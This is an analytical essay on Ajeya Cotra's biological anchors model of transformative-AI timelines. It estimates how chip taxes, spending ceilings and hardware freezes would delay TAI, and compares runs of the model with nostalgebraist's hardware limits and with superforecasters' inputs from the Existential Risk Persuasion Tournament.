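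A 100% chip tax reduces compute by at most 0.30 OOMs, which is the reduction if chips make up the whole cost of compute. That reduction would delay the level otherwise reached in 2050 by 1.3 years, and levels that developers would have reached while spending was still growing quickly by 0.8 years.

The table adds the levels otherwise reached in 2035 and 2070. Its last three columns give the delay in years.

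| Change from 2025 on | OOMs lost by 2050 | OOMs a year left after 2050 | Level of 2035 | Level of 2050 | Level of 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% chip tax | 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 1.00 | 0.234 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Spending doubles every 4 years | 0.86 | 0.296 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Spending frozen at $1 billion | 2.74 | 0.221 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 14 |
| Price of compute halves every 5 years | 1.51 | 0.173 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 16 |
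| Price-performance frozen | 3.01 | 0.113 | 4.8 | 26.6 | 48 |
| Both frozen | 5.75 | 0.100 | 27 | 57 | 84 |

The rule also applies to gains. Cotra's 2022 correction to FLOP per dollar added 0.98 OOMs, which brings the 2050 level forward by 4.2 years, almost exactly the delay that the lower spending ceiling produces. Correcting one starting value therefore shifts the date by about as much as a law that cut the largest training runs by 90% would, but in the opposite direction.

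### One-off cuts and slower growth

A one-off cut, such as a chip tax, lowers compute by the same number of orders of magnitude in every year, so it delays every target equally as long as the growth rate g′ stays constant. The delay rises from 0.8 to 1.3 years around 2043 only because growth slows then, with or without the tax.

When a policy slows growth instead, the loss builds up year by year. If the original rate is g and the restricted rate is g′, the shortfall after n years is n(g − g′), and the delay becomes

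D = n × (g − g′) / g′

If rates stay constant, doubling the time to a target doubles the delay. With a price halving time of 5 years, each additional year to the target adds 0.19 years of delay while spending is still rising quickly, and 0.35 years once spending has reached its ceiling. If price-performance is frozen, each additional year after 2043 adds 1.06 years of delay, so progress that would have taken one year takes slightly more than two.

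With a 0.1% spending ceiling, the delay is zero for targets before 2035. It then grows to 2.8 years for the 2040 level and 4.3 years for the 2043 level. After that it stays constant, so in the long run a lower ceiling has the same effect as a one-off cut that starts late.

Slower spending growth doesn't follow this pattern, because spending still eventually reaches the original ceiling. If spending doubles every 4 years, the delay peaks at about 4.5 years for the level of compute otherwise reached in 2043 and is zero for levels otherwise reached after about 2064.

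Starting later also shortens the delay. If the price of compute begins to halve more slowly in 2035 instead of 2025, the delay in reaching the 2050 level drops from 8.7 to 5.2 years. A spending freeze that starts in 2035 causes a delay of 5.6 years instead of 12.4, because developers are by then spending $32 billion per run and can continue to do so. Much of the growth in spending comes early. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay on Cotra's report, attributes to spending about 6 of the 13 OOMs by which affordable compute grows, algorithms included, in the thirty years after 2020. Half of those 6 come from the increase from $1 million to $1 billion that Cotra expected by 2025, which a policy that starts in 2025 cannot reverse.

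### Why the target date changes the order

Which input matters most depends on how much compute TAI needs. If it needs the amount projected for 2035, halving the growth of spending delays TAI by 2.5 years, and halving the growth of hardware price-performance delays it by 1.9 years. If it needs the amount projected for 2050, the delays are 2.9 and 8.7 years. Freezing spending causes a delay two years longer than freezing price-performance does for the 2035 amount, but 14 years shorter for the 2050 amount.

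Before 2043 spending is the fastest-growing input, so slowing it removes the most compute. After that, spending barely grows even in the original forecast, so slowing it removes little more. Hardware keeps improving at its old pace in that forecast, so the gap between restricted and unrestricted hardware keeps widening. Freezing hardware therefore causes a longer delay than freezing spending for targets after about 2038. When the growth rates are halved instead, the switch comes at targets around 2041.

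Limits on spending therefore produce more delay if TAI needs only as much compute as developers would otherwise have in the mid-2030s, while limits on chipmaking produce more if the requirement is closer to what they would have in 2050. The arithmetic ignores the time that limits on chipmaking take to affect the chips on sale, so the case for spending limits is even stronger if the mid-2030s level is enough.

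The estimates of the longest delays are the least reliable, because they depend on how fast hardware would have improved in the second half of the century. Cotra had little confidence in her forecast for that period. If prices would have stopped falling in 2045 anyway, a policy that froze them in 2025 would have prevented only 20 years of progress.

### When algorithms stop improving

All the figures so far assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for as long as necessary. Cotra limited algorithmic progress to between 2 and 5 OOMs, depending on the anchor, which lengthens the delays. Once algorithms reach the limit, g′ falls and developers need more time to make up the same loss.

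The next table uses each anchor's own halving time and limit in place of the 3-year rate. The second column gives the year in which the largest run first meets the anchor's median requirement. The columns after it show how many years two of the restrictions add.

| Anchor | Median affordable without restriction | Added by a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | Added by a price halving time of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
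| Lifetime | 2028 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Short horizon | 2038 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Genome | 2041 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Medium horizon | 2043 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Evolution | 2077 | 71 | 43 |

Under the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, algorithms reach their limit of 3 OOMs in about 2040. After that, hardware and GDP together add 0.133 OOMs a year, so a tenfold cut takes 7.5 years to make up instead of 4.3. Slower hardware progress causes a 15-year delay. The genome anchor's median is affordable only two or three years earlier, but its algorithms keep improving until 2050, so the same two restrictions cause much shorter delays.

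The 71 years under the evolution anchor have a different cause. Price-performance reaches its maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar in about 2078, just after the unrestricted run has passed the median. The restricted run has not reached the median by then, and its compute can grow only with GDP. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that nothing else adds compute in Cotra's model once hardware and algorithms have reached their limits. At 3% growth, the economy takes 23 years to double and 78 to grow tenfold. Under these conditions, even a chip tax would cause a delay of 23 years. Such delays result from the fixed limits, which are a convenience of the model. Slow but continuing improvement in hardware would shorten them drastically.

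The restrictions delay TAI least under the anchors that would bring it soonest. If the lifetime anchor is right, a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP takes effect seven years too late to delay TAI at all. The same ceiling adds more than seven years under the two longer-horizon anchors, which already put TAI further away.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a short replication of Cotra's model, leaves out algorithmic progress. Its author expects that by the time AI developers can afford as much raw compute as nature used to produce human intelligence, they will be about as good as nature at turning compute into intelligence. If today's algorithms are much worse than that, progress in the meantime should roughly make up the difference. Cotra told the author she found this assumption reasonable.

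*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* compares a maximum of $1 billion per training run with one of $100 billion, a difference of 2 OOMs. If present trends in hardware prices and economic growth continue, compute at a given share of GDP grows by 35% a year, or 0.130 OOMs. Under the delay rule, the lower maximum then adds a delay of about 15 years once both budgets have leveled off. Adding algorithmic progress at 0.100 OOMs a year reduces this to 8.7 years. The second figure seems the better estimate of what a restriction would achieve, because 15 more years of research would presumably leave developers with better algorithms. The replication can ignore this extra progress because it is meant to find the latest plausible dates.

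The replication also includes a scenario in which the economy stops growing and the annual decline in hardware prices slows to 5% of its present rate by 2030. Future hardware progress then totals less than half an OOM. If algorithmic progress does not contribute either, developers under the lower maximum never make up the 2-OOM shortfall, so the delay is permanent.

### Other simplifications

With Cotra's smooth curves, a lower spending ceiling would begin to slow developers somewhat before 2035. The arithmetic here uses abrupt limits instead, which also makes the unrestricted dates too early, especially the distant ones. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that the evolution anchor reaches 50% probability in about 2090 in Cotra's model, 13 years later than in the table above.

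The first table of delays leaves out the maximum for FLOP per dollar. Including it would change only one entry. With spending frozen at $1 billion, developers reach the 2070 level of compute after hardware has stopped improving, so the delay is 20 years instead of the 14 shown in the table.

More seriously, the inputs may not be independent. A reader of the same essay asked how much of the fall in hardware prices was due to rising investment in AI. If investment drives part of it, the reader argued, prices should fall more slowly from about 2040, when spending approaches its ceiling. A policy that held spending down would then slow hardware progress as well. For example, if a freeze at $1 billion also doubled the halving time of prices to 5 years, the loss by 2050 would be 4.24 OOMs. At the remaining growth rate of 0.161 OOMs a year, the delay would be 26 years instead of 12.

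The reader also doubted that every part of a computer would halve in price every 2.5 years. Since 2010 the price of memory had fallen at a rate of tenfold every 14 years or so, roughly half as fast as Cotra assumed for compute as a whole. Memory did not yet limit training, but if compute became cheaper only as fast as memory from 2025 onwards, the level forecast for 2050 would arrive 6.6 years late even without any policy.

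## Runs that limit how far hardware improves

Finding out how much a restriction lowers the probability of TAI by a given date requires running Cotra's model with a changed input. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist reported runs that changed only the maximum compute a dollar can ever buy and kept Cotra's other settings.

| Improvement in FLOP per dollar since 2020 | OOMs | Year prices reach the limit | Chance of TAI by 2100 |
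|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | at once | 34% |
| 144 × 6 | 2.9 | 2044 | 52% |
| 144 × 600 | 4.9 | 2061 | 66% |
| 144 × 60,000 (Cotra's setting) | 6.9 | 2078 | 78% |

The years assume that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as in Cotra's forecast, and then abruptly stops falling.

The factor of 144 is the product of the five sources of improvement that Cotra listed for the next two decades. According to *Biological Anchors*, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so after a 144-fold gain, hardware would still have to improve by another factor of roughly 60,000 to reach her limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Cotra had no similar list for this further improvement and relied on speculative technologies instead.

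More than two thirds of the assumed improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, therefore comes from technologies that nobody could yet build at scale. If hardware stopped improving after the 144-fold gain, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would be about 47%, judging by the runs on either side.

### The dispute over Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people in this dispute mostly use the name for the falling price of compute. Nostalgebraist concluded from his runs that Cotra's forecast depends on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarizes the argument, if compute keeps getting cheaper, there will eventually be enough for anything, even simulating all of animal evolution.

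Scott Alexander, who wrote that essay and *Biological Anchors*, never entirely understood this objection. He replies that the forecast does assume compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, but it also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given such assumptions. The comparison is a little generous to Cotra, because a meteor strike is very unlikely in any given century, whereas an early end to hardware progress is a real possibility. Cotra had to choose a number for it, and that choice can move the answer by 44 percentage points.

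Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* took up nostalgebraist's argument in the same year. Luu had graded the predictions of well-known futurists, and the best of those he could score was right 10% of the time. Many had treated Moore's law as a guarantee of steady progress. Luu thinks a reasonable forecast in 2000 of the computers of 2022 would have put a lot of weight on much slower gains, and would have required knowledge of the industry's roadmaps and the chip designs that might have kept performance growing. The physicist Michio Kaku did expect Moore's law to run into trouble, but he was too confident that some quantum technology would solve the problem.

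Luu sees the same weakness in Cotra's report. He describes its hardware estimate as "pulled from thin air" by someone without deep expertise in semiconductors. The report forecasts about 6 orders of magnitude of improvement and treats 4 as conservative, and Luu asks why anyone should believe either number. He thinks an 80% probability that depends on such a guess deserves less confidence than a plain guess of 80%, because the plain guess is at least clearly uncertain.

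*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a milder version of this criticism, that Cotra's final distribution is too narrow because she chose single numbers for hardware prices, algorithms and spending and so left out her doubts about them. A forecaster who was unsure of the hardware limit and considered the limits in the four runs equally likely would average the results and get 58% for 2100. Doubts about the limit mostly lower the forecast, because even unlimited free compute would, according to Luu, raise it only to 88%, just under the model's maximum of 90%. Luu finds 88% too low for a world with infinite computing power and 34% too high for one in which computers never improve, though he adds that he does not work in the field.

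In the first version of his argument, Luu mistook 34% for the result after a 144-fold improvement, when it is the result with no improvement. A further factor of six then seemed to add 18 percentage points, while the next factor of 10,000 added only 26, and Luu called the model's results nonsensical. The 18 points actually come from a factor of 864. After a reader, ESRogs, pointed this out, Luu corrected the text and called the error "fairly major". He kept his conclusion, saying he had picked the example from a large collection of errors and could have used another.

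### Five points per order of magnitude

In a forum comment, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had traced the mistake. *Biological Anchors* names him as Cotra's fiancé and says he assisted with her report. He disclosed in the comment that the report was his wife's work and that he might be biased.

Christiano thought nostalgebraist and Luu had overstated the importance of Moore's law. He argued that a change from 34% to 78% is significant, but that producing it takes a change of 7 orders of magnitude in the input. He also rejected the claim that the hardware estimate was arbitrary, because basic physics limits how good computers can get, ordinary extrapolation of existing technology gives a lower bound, and the uncertainty between the two is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute training will take. He found it more plausible to object that people can look at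 current AI systems and judge directly how far they are from transforming the world. Some would conclude that transformative AI is closer than the model implies, others that it is further away.

Christiano also gives a rule of thumb in his reply that each OOM of compute adds about 5 percentage points to the probability of TAI, because the model spreads TAI's arrival over about 20 OOMs.

The four runs can be used to test this rule. Going from no improvement to 864-fold improvement adds 18 points over 2.9 OOMs, or 6.1 points per OOM. The next two steps, of 2 OOMs each, add 7 and 6 points per OOM. Luu describes the 34% as the result with no improvement after 2025, by which time Cotra expected a dollar to buy four times as much compute as in 2020. If so, the first step covers only 2.3 OOMs and adds nearly 8 points per OOM.

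Five points per OOM is therefore somewhat low for these runs, as expected, because it is an average over the whole span, including the thinly covered ends, while the runs fall in the middle, where the anchors with the most weight overlap. The rule matches the pace of the forecast better. With Cotra's settings, effective compute grows by 0.37 OOMs a year until 2043, which at 5 points per OOM gives just under 2 points a year. Her probability rises at about that pace, from 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050.

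### From lost compute to lost probability

This rule converts the compute losses calculated for 2050 into losses of probability. The table starts from the probability of about 46% that Hadshar reports for 2050. The low estimate uses Christiano's 5 percentage points per OOM, and the high estimate uses 6.5, the average of the two upper steps.

| Change from 2025 on | OOMs lost by 2050 | Percentage points lost | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
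|---|---|---|---|
| 100% chip tax | 0.30 | 1.5–2 | 44–45% |
| Spending doubles every 4 years | 0.86 | 4–6 | 40–42% |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 1.00 | 5–6.5 | 40–41% |
| Price of compute halves every 5 years | 1.51 | 8–10 | 36–38% |
| Spending frozen at $1 billion | 2.74 | 14–18 | 28–32% |
| Price-performance frozen | 3.01 | 15–20 | 26–31% |
| Both frozen | 5.75 | 29–37 | 9–17% |

The effect of the chip tax is barely larger than the one-point difference between published summaries of Cotra's forecast. Even the lower spending ceiling, which makes the largest training run ten times smaller, reduces the forecast by only 5 or 6 points.

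These losses are small because the training requirement is so uncertain. A tenfold cut in compute changes whether TAI is affordable by 2050 only if the requirement lies between the compute that developers would have had and the tenth of it that remains. For someone confident enough to spread the requirement over 10 OOMs instead of 20, the same cut would lower the probability by twice as many percentage points on average.

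For the last row, the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. If developers could never spend more than $1 billion and a dollar never bought more compute than it did in 2025, the largest training run would stay at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms would raise its effective compute by 2050 to roughly the level that the unrestricted forecast has for 2030, so the probability should be close to the 8% that the model gives for 2030.

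### A permanent limit on chip technology

The runs can also represent a policy that caps chip technology at a certain level. Suppose governments worldwide capped FLOP per dollar at 864 times its 2020 level. At Cotra's pace, chipmakers would not reach that level until 2044, so the policy would have almost no effect on the forecast before then. It would lower the forecast probability for 2100 by a third, from 78% to 52%.

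A complete freeze in 2025 takes effect immediately, but the resulting loss of probability also builds up slowly. Compute would be 1.2 OOMs lower by 2035 and 2.4 lower by 2045. Under the rule, this lowers the probability by 6 to 8 points by 2035 and by 12 to 16 points by 2045, roughly a third of what Cotra's forecast would have reached by then. By 2100 the loss is 44 points. Christiano, thinking of the near term, wrote that the hardware limit would not dramatically change anyone's 10-year or 20-year forecast. That is right for a limit well above today's technology, but for a complete freeze it holds only in the first decade or so.

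The remaining 34% reflects growth in spending as well as algorithmic progress, even though computers never improve again in that run. At the ceiling of 1% of GDP, the largest training run in 2100 costs about $2.4 trillion. With 2025 hardware, that pays for about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,400 times as much as the $1 billion run of 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a passage in which nostalgebraist attributed the 34% to "just algorithmic progress and no Moore's Law", which leaves out the growth in spending.

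Better algorithms then add 2 to 5 OOMs of effective compute, depending on the anchor. Under the lifetime anchor, effective compute is then about 4 OOMs above the median requirement, so nearly all of that anchor's 5% weight counts toward the total. Under the short-horizon and genome anchors, it about equals the median, so they contribute half their weights, or 12 to 13 points together. *Biological Anchors* gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20% instead of Epoch AI's 15%, which would add 2 or 3 points. Most of the rest has to come from the medium-horizon anchor. Its median requirement is still about 30 times the available effective compute, but it has the largest weight, and part of its wide distribution is within reach.

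If both spending and hardware stayed at their 2025 levels until 2100, the probability would again be close to 8%, because algorithms reach their limits around the middle of the century and nothing else improves. Growth in spending therefore accounts for about 26 of the 34 percentage points.

With hardware frozen, the chance of TAI is also nearly as high by 2050 (about 30%) as by 2100 (34%). By 2050 spending has reached its ceiling and most of the algorithmic gains have been used up. Over the next fifty years only GDP growth adds compute, a little over fourfold in total, which raises the chance by 3 or 4 points.

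The effect of a limit on chip technology also depends on how far hardware would have improved without it. If progress would have ended at 864 times the 2020 level anyway, a complete freeze lowers the forecast for 2100 from 52% to 34%, a drop of 18 percentage points instead of 44.

One reason to expect hardware improvement to end early is that the cost of chip factories is growing faster than the economy. A reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* therefore suspected that part of the past improvement happened only because the industry kept taking a larger share of the economy, and that share cannot grow forever.

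A participant in another forum discussion argued that continued hardware improvement probably requires exponentially growing research budgets, so if total spending on chips levels off, companies such as Nvidia will stop increasing their research spending and progress might drop to nearly nothing. Another participant replied that transistor counts per chip have mostly stopped doubling, yet compute has kept getting cheaper. That is some evidence that progress can outlast a particular technology, but it does not show that progress would continue if spending leveled off.

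The largest run reaches Cotra's spending ceiling in about 2043. If total spending on chips levelled off then and hardware progress stopped at the same time, a dollar would buy about 600 times as much compute as in 2020, and the chance of TAI by 2100 would be about 51% without any policy.

The figures for 2100 also assume that the limit holds for the rest of the century. If governments lifted a complete freeze in 2080 and prices resumed their old decline, a dollar would buy 256 times as much compute in 2100 as it did in 2080. At the rates found in the runs, this would restore about 15 of the 44 points.

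### Whether the limit will matter

In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much", because AI seemed on track to reach the required level before hardware stopped getting cheaper. He still credits nostalgebraist with the broader insight that an elaborate model's result can depend on one or two guessed inputs.

Alexander's judgement applies to how far hardware can eventually improve. The pace of improvement matters in every year before the limit, since developers can afford today's training runs only because compute has become so much cheaper. His judgement is also a forecast, and whether it holds depends on the anchor. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the median requirement becomes affordable in about 2043, one year before an 864-fold limit would take effect, so the limit causes no delay. Under the long-horizon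 anchor, the median requirement would become affordable in about 2055 without the limit, but with it, the largest training run in 2100 would still provide only about a quarter of the required compute.

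## Runs that replace Cotra's inputs with forecasters' lower ones

Nostalgebraist changed only the hardware limit in Cotra's model, while the Forecasting Research Institute changed five inputs at once. The institute's exercise is the fullest published run of the model that combines low spending with slow hardware.

The new values came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on existential risks or superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events over months or a few years. They discussed the questions in teams and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Hadshar, who wrote up the comparison with the institute, concentrates on the superforecasters, 31 or 32 of whom answered each relevant question, compared with only five or six AI specialists.

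### How the forecasts became inputs

Three of the tournament's questions roughly match inputs to the model. The institute asked what the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost, what a fixed amount of computing speed would cost on a widely used processor, and how much more efficient training image classifiers would become. Participants answered the first two for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the third for 2024 and 2030.

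Hadshar used the 2024 forecasts as starting levels and calculated each growth rate from the forecasts for the first and last dates. The table compares the results with Cotra's 2020 settings. "Aggressive" settings are those that make early TAI more likely.

| Input | Cotra | Median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
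| Spending doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Training requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

The spending ceiling, the growth of GDP, the maximum for FLOP per dollar and the six anchors stayed as Cotra had set them.

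For the two outer columns, Hadshar used the typical superforecaster's 5th and 95th percentile values. She treats the results as a 90% confidence interval. The true interval is probably narrower, because all the inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction at once to reach either end.

Using a single doubling time also understates how fast the forecasters expected spending to grow at first. Their median for 2030 was a $100 million training run, nearly three times the 2024 figure, with much slower growth afterwards. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years reaches less than $60 million by 2030, so the model's early probabilities are a little lower than the forecasts justify.

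The algorithmic input is the weakest match. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* tracked the compute needed to train a network to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the tournament asked participants to extend that series to 2030. The model applies their answer to TAI until 2100. Cotra started from the same measurements but assumed slower progress for TAI.

### What the model gave

| Inputs | TAI affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year the probability reaches 50% |
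|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Even the most aggressive inputs give lower probabilities than Cotra's. Hadshar also ran the model with forecasts from 14 to 21 experts across all fields. The results were similar, except that the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a probability of about 51% by 2050, the only result from the tournament above Cotra's own.

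The next table shows how much compute the largest training run has in 2050, so that these results can be compared with the earlier restrictions. It uses the simplified growth curves from the delay calculation.

| Inputs | Cost of the largest run in 2050 | FLOP per dollar in 2050 | FLOP in the largest run | OOMs below Cotra | Percentage points below Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $550 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | – | – |
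| Median | $275 million | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 | 26 |
| Most aggressive | $930 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 | 14 |
| Most conservative | $47 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 | 39 |

Each lost OOM therefore lowers the probability by 6 to 6.4 percentage points, close to the result in nostalgebraist's runs. The delay rule also works well here. With the median inputs, spending and hardware together add 0.109 OOMs of compute a year, and by 2050 algorithms have little room left to improve under Cotra's limits. Developers would need about 39 years to make up the missing 4.2 OOMs, which moves a median of 2050 to 2089, close to the model's result of about 2090.

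The aggressive case comes close to isolating the effect of spending. Chips in 2050 are almost three times as cost-effective as in Cotra's forecast, so the whole loss comes from the smaller budget. The largest training run costs $930 million, about as much as under a permanent freeze at $1 billion. Without the cheaper chips, the model's estimate would fall from 32% to about 29%, within the 28–32% range estimated earlier for such a freeze.

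The conservative case resembles a freeze on both spending and hardware. Its largest training run in 2050 uses less than half the compute that $1 billion would buy at Cotra's 2025 prices, and its algorithms also improve slowly. The case gives a probability of 7%, which supports the earlier conclusion that freezing both would leave it close to 8%.

Hadshar identifies the doubling time of spending as the largest single cause of the difference, and the halving time of the price of compute as the other main cause. The low starting budget matters mainly because spending then grows so slowly. A developer who spent $35 million on a training run in 2025 and doubled that amount every two years would spend about $200 billion per run by 2050, within a factor of three of Cotra's forecast. With a doubling time of 8.4 years, the largest training run in 2100 would cost about $17 billion, a level Cotra expected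 spending to reach in the early 2030s.

The hardware forecasts start slightly above Cotra's 2020 figure, and the two price curves meet by 2030. The fall from 8% to 3% by 2030 is therefore due entirely to lower spending, and slower hardware progress becomes important only later.

### Why the forecasters expected so little

None of the teams' reasons for low spending in Hadshar's collection is a government limit on compute. Several forecasters thought that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for years. Companies such as Meta and Google were cutting costs, and language models seemed likely to run short of text to train on. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models, so budgets could stay flat. One team suggested that developers might build AI out of many separately trained parts, which would keep each training run small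 even if total spending rose a lot.

The forecasters with higher figures started from what companies or governments could afford, as Cotra had. They mentioned competition between rich companies, a national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the possibility that AI would enlarge the economy so much that present budgets were not a useful guide. The forecasters with lower figures mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor.

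Some reasons for slow hardware progress are more like a restriction on compute. A war over Taiwan could raise chip prices and hold back development, and one team thought that moving chip production to the United States might take decades. Both would reduce the supply of chips much as limits on factories would. The other reasons were physical limits, weak demand for more efficient chips, competition for raw materials, and a shift of effort from raw speed to memory.

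Part of the pessimism was a mistake, because many forecasters took their prices from an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted future prices higher than those chipmakers had already achieved. In one team, five of the eight members did this.

### Reading the results as a restriction

The forecasters assumed no policy, so developers in the median case choose to spend little. If a legal limit held spending to the same level, they would want to spend far more than it allowed. They could put the money into better algorithms, experiments below the limit or a move to another country, and some would break the rule. The exercise therefore overstates what such a limit would achieve.

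The low starting budget exaggerates the effect too, because a policy that begins in 2025 cannot undo past spending. If spending and hardware start from Cotra's levels and only their growth slows to the forecasters' median rates, the loss by 2050 is 3.0 OOMs. The lower starting budget removes almost 1.5 OOMs more, and the better starting price of chips adds back about a quarter of an OOM. At 6 percentage points per OOM, a policy that changed only the growth rates would reduce the probability for 2050 from 46% to about 28%, instead of 20%. The delay would be about 28 years instead of 39.

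Faster algorithmic progress works in the opposite direction by making up for some of the missing compute. This matters most in the first years. By 2050, even at Cotra's slower pace, algorithmic progress has reached her limit for every anchor except evolution, which contributes almost nothing by then. If the exercise kept those limits, as it appears to have done, faster progress could hardly change the 2050 result.

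A check by Hadshar fits this explanation. She estimated that Cotra had multiplied the halving time measured on image classifiers by about 1.7, and she applied the same factor to the forecasts. This raised the median halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years but did not significantly change the model's outputs.

Keeping the anchors fixed can bias the estimated effect of a restriction in either direction. If TAI needs very little compute, the exercise overstates the effect. Under the lifetime anchor, for example, the median requirement becomes affordable in the early 2030s with the forecasters' inputs, only a few years later than with Cotra's. But if someone is confident that training TAI with the algorithms of 2050 will take between 10²⁸ and 10³² FLOP, then whether training is affordable in 2050 depends on which inputs are used, and a fall of 26 points greatly understates the effect.

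One reader of Hadshar's work made a stronger version of this objection, arguing that the training requirement is the most subjective and most important input. With a distribution the reader found reasonable, Cotra's other settings gave a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the input is important but replied that anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution still has to move the median by some 40 years, which is a large change.

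Another participant thought the forecasters' prediction of almost no spending growth would noticeably delay even the reader's early date, but added that forecasters who believed in such a low requirement would probably have predicted higher spending. Companies do spend more when success looks close, so a low requirement combined with low spending is unlikely without a policy. A successful government restriction would produce that combination by holding spending down even while everyone believed TAI was near.

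The institute also put the forecasts into a model with no biological anchors. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, estimates the training requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with compute. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, reports these results:

| Output | Epoch AI's default inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
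|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again had the largest effect. In Epoch AI's defaults, spending grows by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range is 6% to 11%. The starting budgets, $60 million and $35 million, are close enough to make little difference. Hardware stayed at Epoch AI's values because the tournament's question did not match the model's input.

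The forecast halving time for algorithms, 1.6 years, is shorter than Cotra's but longer than Epoch AI's, so in Epoch AI's model it adds to the fall in probability instead of offsetting it. Restricting spending alone would therefore cause less than the full 32-point drop by 2050. Still, slow spending growth produces a delay of decades in both models, although they estimate the training requirement in entirely different ways.

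### What the forecasters themselves believed

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%. Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' median inputs, gives about 35%. Hadshar warns that the model's output does not summarize the superforecasters' views, and that they would probably have rejected some of its assumptions.

The two figures measure different things. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Cotra's model estimates only the chance that someone could afford the training, and the resulting system might still take decades to change the economy. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Many of them evidently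 thought such systems could exist without causing explosive growth.

Some of the answers also contradict each other. The median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year up to 2100, but a 3.75% chance that it would do so by 2070. About 26% of superforecasters thought artificial general intelligence was at least as likely as not by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The experts were no more consistent, giving 10% to explosive growth by 2100 but 16% to TAI by 2070.

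The gap between 35% and 3.75% comes from the forecasters' doubts about everything in the model other than spending, chips and algorithms. Those doubts would apply equally without a compute restriction, so the gap is not evidence of a restriction's effect. Estimating that effect requires two probabilities based on the same view of the training requirement, such as the 46% and 20% for 2050. Someone who shared the superforecasters' general scepticism would start from a much lower probability, so a restriction could remove only a few percentage points.

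### Other people's preferred inputs

Rose Hadshar also chose her own inputs, mostly in early 2023. She based them on Cotra's and the forecasters' arguments, without doing new research, and disclosed that she had worked with the institute since November 2022.

Her figures are mostly closer to Cotra's. For 2025 she assumed a largest training run of $650 million, halfway between Cotra's main figure and the $300 million that Cotra considered conservative. She assumed that spending would double every 3 years, because she thought Cotra's reasoning described an upper bound. That reasoning assumes a clear incentive to build TAI and a national effort comparable to the Apollo programme, neither of which is guaranteed. She saw little reason to rely on the forecasters' much slower growth when their figures for the next few years already looked wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters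 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later found that superforecasters in particular had underestimated AI progress.

For hardware, Hadshar used the forecasters' shortest halving time, 2.6 years, and a starting level of about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. She assumed that the training requirement would halve every 1.3 to 2.3 years, depending on the anchor, because a newer study of image classifiers had found faster progress than the one Cotra used.

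With these inputs the model gives about 53% by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's 46%, even though spending grows and hardware improves more slowly than in her forecast. The result is higher because a dollar buys 15 times as much compute in 2025 as Cotra assumed in 2020. This adds almost 1.2 OOMs, while the slower growth and smaller first budget subtract only a little more than half an OOM by 2050. Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her own forecast, because she had not formed a view on the training requirement and distrusted models this sensitive to their inputs.

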